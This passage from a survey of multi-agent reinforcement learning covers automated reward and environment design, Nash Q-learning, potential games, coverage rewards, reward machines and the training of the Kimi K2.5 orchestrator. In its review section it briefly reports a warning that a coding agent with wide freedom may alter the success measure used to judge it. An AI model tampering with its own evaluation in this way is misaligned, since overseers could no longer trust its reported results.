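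Researchers have since automated more of this work. *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) applied the idea to a team of traffic lights at 16 intersections in Hangzhou. A language model wrote traffic scenarios of increasing difficulty and adjusted the rewards, while a standard multi-agent learner trained on them. With the adjusted rewards, the average return rose only from 157.04 to 158.87, but its variation late in training fell from 1.95% to 0.76%. A version with ordinary rewards and less restricted scenarios had the highest average, 160.23, and the most variation. With four runs per version, these small differences in the average are weak evidence. The version with adjusted rewards also pushed the learner to imitate a policy suggested by the language model, so the steadier results may not come from the rewards.

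*A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) proposes a similar method for running electricity grids and describes environment design as underexplored. In robotics, coding agents now do much of the work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people first help an agent build safety limits, an automatic test of success and a way to reset the robot. Coding agents then improve the robot's policy without further human help.

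*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews two systems that write or revise more than the rewards. HARBOR writes the rewards, the simulated environment and the training scripts. In four tasks on real robots, its policies succeeded in at most two of ten trials when trained in one simulator, but in four to nine when trained in any of three others. RoboCoach revises the training code as well as the rewards. Its policies succeeded in 68% of trials on real robots, compared with 51% for reference policies with the same budget. The review warns that an agent with this much freedom may alter the measurement used to judge its work. Keeping a separate definition of success is therefore even more important than when a person adjusts the rewards.

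### Task first or algorithm first

*Part 3. A Collective Survey of MARL*, in the documentation for the multi-agent learning library MARLlib, discusses a similar-sounding choice between building an algorithm for one specific task ("task first") and building one for tasks in general ("algorithm first"). It describes a trade-off in which an algorithm that exploits the features of one task tends to be less useful elsewhere. For example, value decomposition suits teams with a common goal, while centralised critics also work when agents have conflicting goals.

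Both of these options leave the rewards unchanged. Fulda and Ventura's term "algorithm-oriented" covers even an algorithm built for a single task. But their argument for the algorithm-oriented approach depends on generality, so it doesn't support a learner that works in only one task. The MARLlib paper also suggests testing generality directly, by changing the payoffs in a small matrix game and counting how many versions an algorithm can solve.

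### The preference that remains

Despite these objections, designers should put their effort into a reusable method if they can measure success, do not know the best joint behaviour and expect to face many tasks. They should judge the method by the original measure of success. It may be a learner on its own or a standard learner with a program that rewrites its training rewards. The objections do refute the broader claim that one kind of learner is better whatever the rewards are.

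Adjusting payoffs by hand for each new task takes expert time and is error-prone, which is still a reason to prefer a general-purpose learner. But this reason concerns effort and risk, and does not imply that the learner will perform better on any particular task.

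## When does it pay to constrain the environment?

Setting payoffs by hand for each task takes effort, but constraining the environment can save effort on the learner. Fulda and Ventura observed that an algorithm does not have to solve a problem that the environment already rules out. In some tasks, a constraint makes it possible to prove that simple learners will converge, and in others it lets a team learn something that unconstrained learners fail to learn.

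### Nash Q-learning

Fulda and Ventura's example of a proof that relies on a constraint was Nash Q-learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman introduced in 1998 for agents whose interests may conflict. Each agent keeps a table of values for joint actions. Ordinary Q-learning would update an entry with the highest value in the next state, but an agent cannot count on getting that value if the others want something else. Nash Q-learning instead treats the next state as a one-step game, works out a Nash equilibrium of that game and uses the agent's payoff there:

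Qᵢ(s, **a**) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, **a**) + α [ rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′) ]

If the next state is the stag hunt described earlier, Nashᵢ(s′) is 4 when the agents expect to hunt stag and 3 when they expect to hunt hare. Agents that switch between the two have no fixed value to converge to. The proof therefore assumes that every one-step game the agents meet has an equilibrium that is either a global optimum, which gives every agent its highest payoff, or a saddle point, where no agent is worse off if another deviates. It also assumes that the agents use the same kind throughout.

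*Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to a step in the original convergence proof for Nash Q-learning and repaired the proof with stronger assumptions. These assumptions may be stricter than necessary in practice. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested the method on two grid games that both violated them. Learning always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

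In a team with a shared reward, the highest entry in the payoff table is always a global optimum. Joint-action learners that know the payoffs can therefore coordinate by each playing their part of that entry, unless several entries tie for highest. Lowering one of the two 10s in the penalty game to 9 would break the tie and let these learners coordinate, but it does not help independent learners.

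The constraint isn't necessary here, because optimal adaptive learning, the algorithm described earlier from Wang and Sandholm's *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002), also handles ties. The only benefit of a unique optimum is that the designer can leave out the tie-breaking part of the algorithm.

### Potential games

Independent learners can't see joint actions, so they need a different constraint. In many games they never settle, because each agent's adjustment gives another a reason to change. The designer can prevent this with rewards that make the task a Markov potential game. In such a game, one function Φ of the joint policy reflects every agent's incentives. Whenever agent i alone changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′, its expected return changes by exactly as much as Φ:

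Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

An agent that improves its own return therefore also raises Φ, so all the agents are in effect optimizing the same function. A shared reward always has this property, with the team's return as Φ. Difference rewards have it in one-step games.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that independent policy-gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, worked out how quickly such learners reach a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy. With exact gradients, the number of iterations grows as 1/ε² and does not explicitly depend on the number of states. If agents must estimate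 the gradients from experience, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε can take 32 times as much data.

A related method, natural policy gradient, also converges under mild conditions, according to *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021). The method was much faster than ordinary policy gradient in experiments, but the proof assumes that each learner is told exactly how good its actions are. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) extends convergence to agents that observe only their payoffs, in games where their interests are either identical or directly opposed.

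All of these results guarantee an equilibrium, but not the best one. For example, the climbing game is a potential game, and a team stuck at the suboptimal equilibrium (b, b) still satisfies the theorems.

Leonardos and colleagues show that a task can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the one-step game in every state is a potential game. A designer who sets rewards state by state therefore also has to check how those rewards combine over time.

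### A guaranteed share of the optimum

For some tasks, designed rewards also limit how bad an equilibrium can be. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) studies tasks such as drones watching the edge of a wildfire. Each agent picks one site from its own list, and the team earns the value of every site that at least one agent covers. If j agents choose a site worth v, each receives v × f(j), where f(1) = 1 and f never rises as j grows. The designer has to choose f without knowing the sites, their values or which agents can reach them.

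The table shows the share of the optimum that large teams are guaranteed to earn under several rewards, whatever the sites are. The figures assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium in which none of them randomises.

| Reward | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 50% | 100% |
| Difference reward | 50% | 100% |
| Equal split of a site's value | 50% | 50% |
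| Best rule for the worst case | 63% | 63% |

The 63% is 1 − 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718. No efficient centralised algorithm can guarantee more on every task of this kind unless P = NP. With at most ten agents per site, the best rule gives each agent a reward of 100% of the site's value if it is alone, 42% if two agents are there and 25% if three are.

An example with two drones shows why this can work better than the team's own reward. Drone 1 can watch a site worth 10 or one worth 9, while drone 2 can watch the site worth 10 or do nothing. If drone 1 watches the site worth 10 and drone 2 stays idle, neither can raise the shared reward by changing its choice alone, so the team is stuck at 10 instead of 19. For two agents, the best rule gives each half the value of a site they share. Drone 2 then gets 5 by joining drone 1, and drone 1 gets 9 instead of 5 by moving to the other site.

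The same rule does harm if both drones can reach both sites and the sites are worth 10 and 4. The team earns the most, 14, when the drones take different sites, but the drone at the poorer site can raise its own reward from 4 to 5 by moving to the richer site and splitting the 10. Both drones end up there, and the team earns 10. With a difference reward, the drone would gain nothing by moving, so the best arrangement would be stable.

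Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that, for any rule of this form, raising the guarantee for the worst equilibrium above 50% lowers the guarantee for the best. They could avoid this trade-off only by giving agents more information (roughly, the value of the best uncovered site) and letting each agent's reward switch between the two rules based on that information.

In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) tested such rewards on 100,000 random games in which ten vehicles choose among targets and each vehicle succeeds with probability 0.8. The best rule guarantees 68.8% of the optimum, and difference rewards guarantee 55.6%. The worst equilibria found in the tests earned 80.2% and 71.5%, respectively. In a second test, 100 network nodes each chose up to five of 1,000 items to store. The nodes took turns choosing their best option and settled within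 11 rounds. The designed rule did better on average than an equal split.

These tasks have diminishing returns, so a second agent at a site adds less than the first. The guarantees become much weaker when agents need each other. Suppose each of 20 agents can do a private job worth 1 or join a common job worth j² when j agents work on it. If all of them work privately, the team earns 20 of a possible 400, or 5%. An agent that moved to the common job alone would still earn only 1, so it has no reason to move. Paccagnan and Marden's result for such tasks gives 5% as the best guarantee for 20 agents. Designers most need help with coordination on tasks like these and the stag hunt, but a local payment rule can guarantee very little there.

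### Splitting a team task into individual ones

A long task with one reward at the end poses a different problem, since agents may never reach the reward by chance. A designer who knows the order of the steps can split the task into separate ones. Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a reward machine, a diagram of the stages of a task and the events that lead from one stage to the next.

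In one task, agent 1 must reach a goal behind a red barrier. It first presses a yellow button that lets agent 2 through to a green one. The green button lets agent 3 through, and agents 2 and 3 must then stand on a red button together to open the red barrier. The designer lists the events that concern each agent, and an algorithm merges all the stages that the agent cannot tell apart. This reduces agent 1's task to pressing the yellow button, waiting for the red button to be pressed, and going to the goal.

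A computer can check whether the individual machines, run side by side, are equivalent to the original. If they are, the team completes its task exactly when every agent completes its own. So if each of ten agents, for example, completes its task in 99% of the team's attempts, the team succeeds in at least 90% and at most 99% of them.

Each agent can then train alone. When it would need its teammates, the program simulates their success with a probability of 0.3 per step. This is as optimistic as distributed Q-learning, but the optimism is part of the training environment, and the agent is an ordinary Q-learner.

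In the hardest test, ten agents on a 10 × 10 grid all had to be at their meeting points at the same moment before going on to separate goals. If they wandered independently at random, they would all be in the right cells in about one step out of 10²⁰. Agents with individual reward machines learned the task quickly. Neither independent Q-learners nor learners with ready-made sub-goals solved it in the time allowed, although Neary and colleagues gave both a memory of the team's progress. With only two agents, the learners with sub-goals did slightly better than those with reward machines, so splitting the task helped mainly in larger teams.

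The method assumes that agents never interfere with each other, and it needs someone to choose how to split the task. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limits. Its program generates ten valid splits and tries them during training, increasingly favouring the ones that have worked well. One neural network learns all the sub-tasks, so what an agent learns under one split remains useful under another.

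In Shah and colleagues' repair task, two of three robots meet at a headquarters, and the team then visits two stations. A hazardous area around the stations holds only one robot at a time. A robot that has finished its job there has no reason to leave, even if it is blocking a teammate. Shah and colleagues therefore show each robot the progress of the whole task and add a small reward for finishing it. When they removed the progress information, the team largely failed at the task.

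The full method beat both a split chosen in advance and training without a split in all five environments. Each result averages only five runs, and the reported scores are for whichever split was doing best at the time, which somewhat inflates the method's results. Still, the repair task shows that a logically valid split can fail because the agents share a physical space.

### Changing the reward and the search together

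Designers can combine the two approaches. *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Colby and Tumer, 2012) combines a better individual reward with a change to the search. It uses cooperative coevolution, in which each agent has its own population of neural networks. In each generation, the program adds mutated copies of the networks, forms random teams with one member from each population, scores the members and keeps about half of the networks.

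Colby and Tumer compared four ways of scoring the networks. The baseline gave every member the team's result, and the second used the difference reward. The third added leniency by letting each network play in up to ten teams and keep its best score, with fewer teams as evolution went on. In the fourth, half of a network's score was its difference reward in its own team. The other half was how much the result of the best team found so far changed when the network replaced its counterpart in that team. They call the record of these best teams a hall of fame.

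In one task, agents had to spread out as far as possible on a plane. In the other, rovers had to get close to points of interest, and only the closest rover to each point counted. Teams had 10 to 100 members, and each experiment had 100 runs in the first task and 50 in the second. Difference rewards improved performance by up to 50% over the baseline, and adding the hall of fame raised the improvement to up to 75%. The gap grew with team size. Leniency made almost no difference to teams of ten in the spreading task but helped larger ones.

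The climbing game suggests why the combination works. With c as the default action, agent 1's difference rewards against a random partner average −8, −7.33 and 0 for a, b and c, as calculated earlier. Suppose the best team so far has played (a, a). Replacing agent 1's action in that team changes the result by 0 for a, −41 for b and −11 for c. Averaging the two values for each action gives −4, −24.2 and −5.5, so a scores highest. Action a also scores highest for agent 2, by a smaller margin. The team has to try (a, a) only once, but a lucky 14 from a noisy (b, b) would replace it as the best team.

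Colby and Tumer did not test the hall of fame with the plain team score, so it is unclear how much of the 75% depends on the difference reward.

### Auxiliary rewards that do not change the goal

The main risk of auxiliary rewards is that agents learn to pursue them instead of the goal. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) separates the two with a method called MATE. Each agent learns one policy for the true reward and one for each auxiliary reward, and a controller chooses which policy acts at each step. The controller learns only from the true reward, while all the policies learn from the same experience.

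Yang and colleagues tested MATE on a StarCraft battle with three marines per side. The true reward, 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, came too rarely to learn from. The auxiliary reward counted damage to the enemy but did not reward staying alive. Agents that learned directly from the auxiliary reward, alone or added to the true reward, won about half of their battles. MATE reached a win rate close to 100% with two learning algorithms. IRAT, an older method that limits how far the policy for the team's reward and the policy for the individual reward can differ, did as well with the one algorithm the researchers tried it on.

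This result comes from one battle with one flawed reward. The agents also have to train several policies instead of one. The proof that MATE finds the best policy assumes that the underlying learner finds it. Keeping the rewards separate prevents the auxiliary reward from changing the goal, but does not by itself prevent action shadowing among agents that pursue the true goal.

### Teams of language models

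Some language model developers constrain the training environment in a similar way. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to lead a swarm of sub-agents. This model, the orchestrator, divides a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. Only the orchestrator learns, because the sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator treats their answers as observations from its environment.

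Kimi Team give two reasons for not training all the agents together: credit is hard to assign, and training becomes unstable. Whether the final answer is right or wrong does not show which sub-agents did their part well. Freezing the sub-agents leaves a single learner whose partners never change, but that learner can only find the best reply to those partners. In the climbing game, an agent can earn 11 if its partner always plays a, but no more than 7 if its partner is frozen at b.

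Moonshot also changed the reward. During training, the orchestrator received

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures success at the task, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents and r_finish rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. Without r_parallel, the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself. This resembles action shadowing, since delegating looks bad until the orchestrator has learned to do it well. But rewarding parallel work alone would encourage it to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which is why r_finish is there. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that the final policy was optimised for the task itself.

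The training also limited time in a way that favours a good division of work. At each stage, only the steps of the orchestrator and the slowest sub-agent count towards the limit. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage counts as 41 steps. If the sub-agents split the same 62 steps as evenly as possible, it counts as 22.

On broad search tasks, the swarm scored 79.0% for finding the right items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to the frozen sub-agents or the temporary rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

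*SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but it saved no more time through parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Running more agents at once therefore does not always save more time, which supports Moonshot's decision to phase out the reward for running agents in parallel.

Several language models can also be trained together. Li, Tian and colleagues trained pairs of models with a shared reward, and these did almost as well as pairs with individual credit on the larger of their mathematics tests. But credit is much easier to assign in a pair than in a swarm of dozens, so the result does not show that freezing was unnecessary for Moonshot.

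### Conditions that favour a constraint

Constraining the environment is easiest when the designer controls the rewards, as in a simulator or a company's own data network. If the agents belong to different people or firms, someone has to pay for the change. The coverage rules help here because the agents at a site never receive more in total than the site is worth. Making action *a* dominant in the climbing game requires promising much larger payments, although these promises cost nothing if everyone believes them.

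The designer also needs to know something about good joint behaviour, though not necessarily the solution. To write a reward machine, the designer only needs to know which events must happen and in what order, and the agents learn how to bring them about. To write the coverage rules, the designer only needs to know that extra agents at a site add nothing. A designer who knows neither the steps nor how the agents affect each other has little to base a constraint on, and is better off with a general-purpose learner or an automated search for rewards.

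The case for constraining the environment is stronger with larger teams. With two agents, a joint-action table is small and the agents may find the reward by chance. Neary and colleagues estimated that a central table for just three agents in their grid tasks would need about two billion entries. The reward machines had their clearest advantage in large teams, as did Colby and Tumer's difference rewards.

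It also matters whether the constraint will still be there when the trained team is deployed. A permanent constraint, such as one-way aisles in a warehouse, can safely replace some of what the agents would otherwise have to learn, but a temporary one must lead to behaviour that stays stable without it. Suppose two agents learn (a, a) under payoffs that make a the dominant action, and the designer then restores the original climbing game. Each agent still does best to play a if it expects its partner to play a at least 77% of the time, whatever the partner does the rest of the time. A bonus that taught them (c, c) would lose its effect as soon as it ended, because (c, c) is not an equilibrium of the original game. Even agents trained to play (a, a) would have no experience of the −30 they get when one of them plays b instead, so the designer should restore the penalties while the agents can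 still learn from them.
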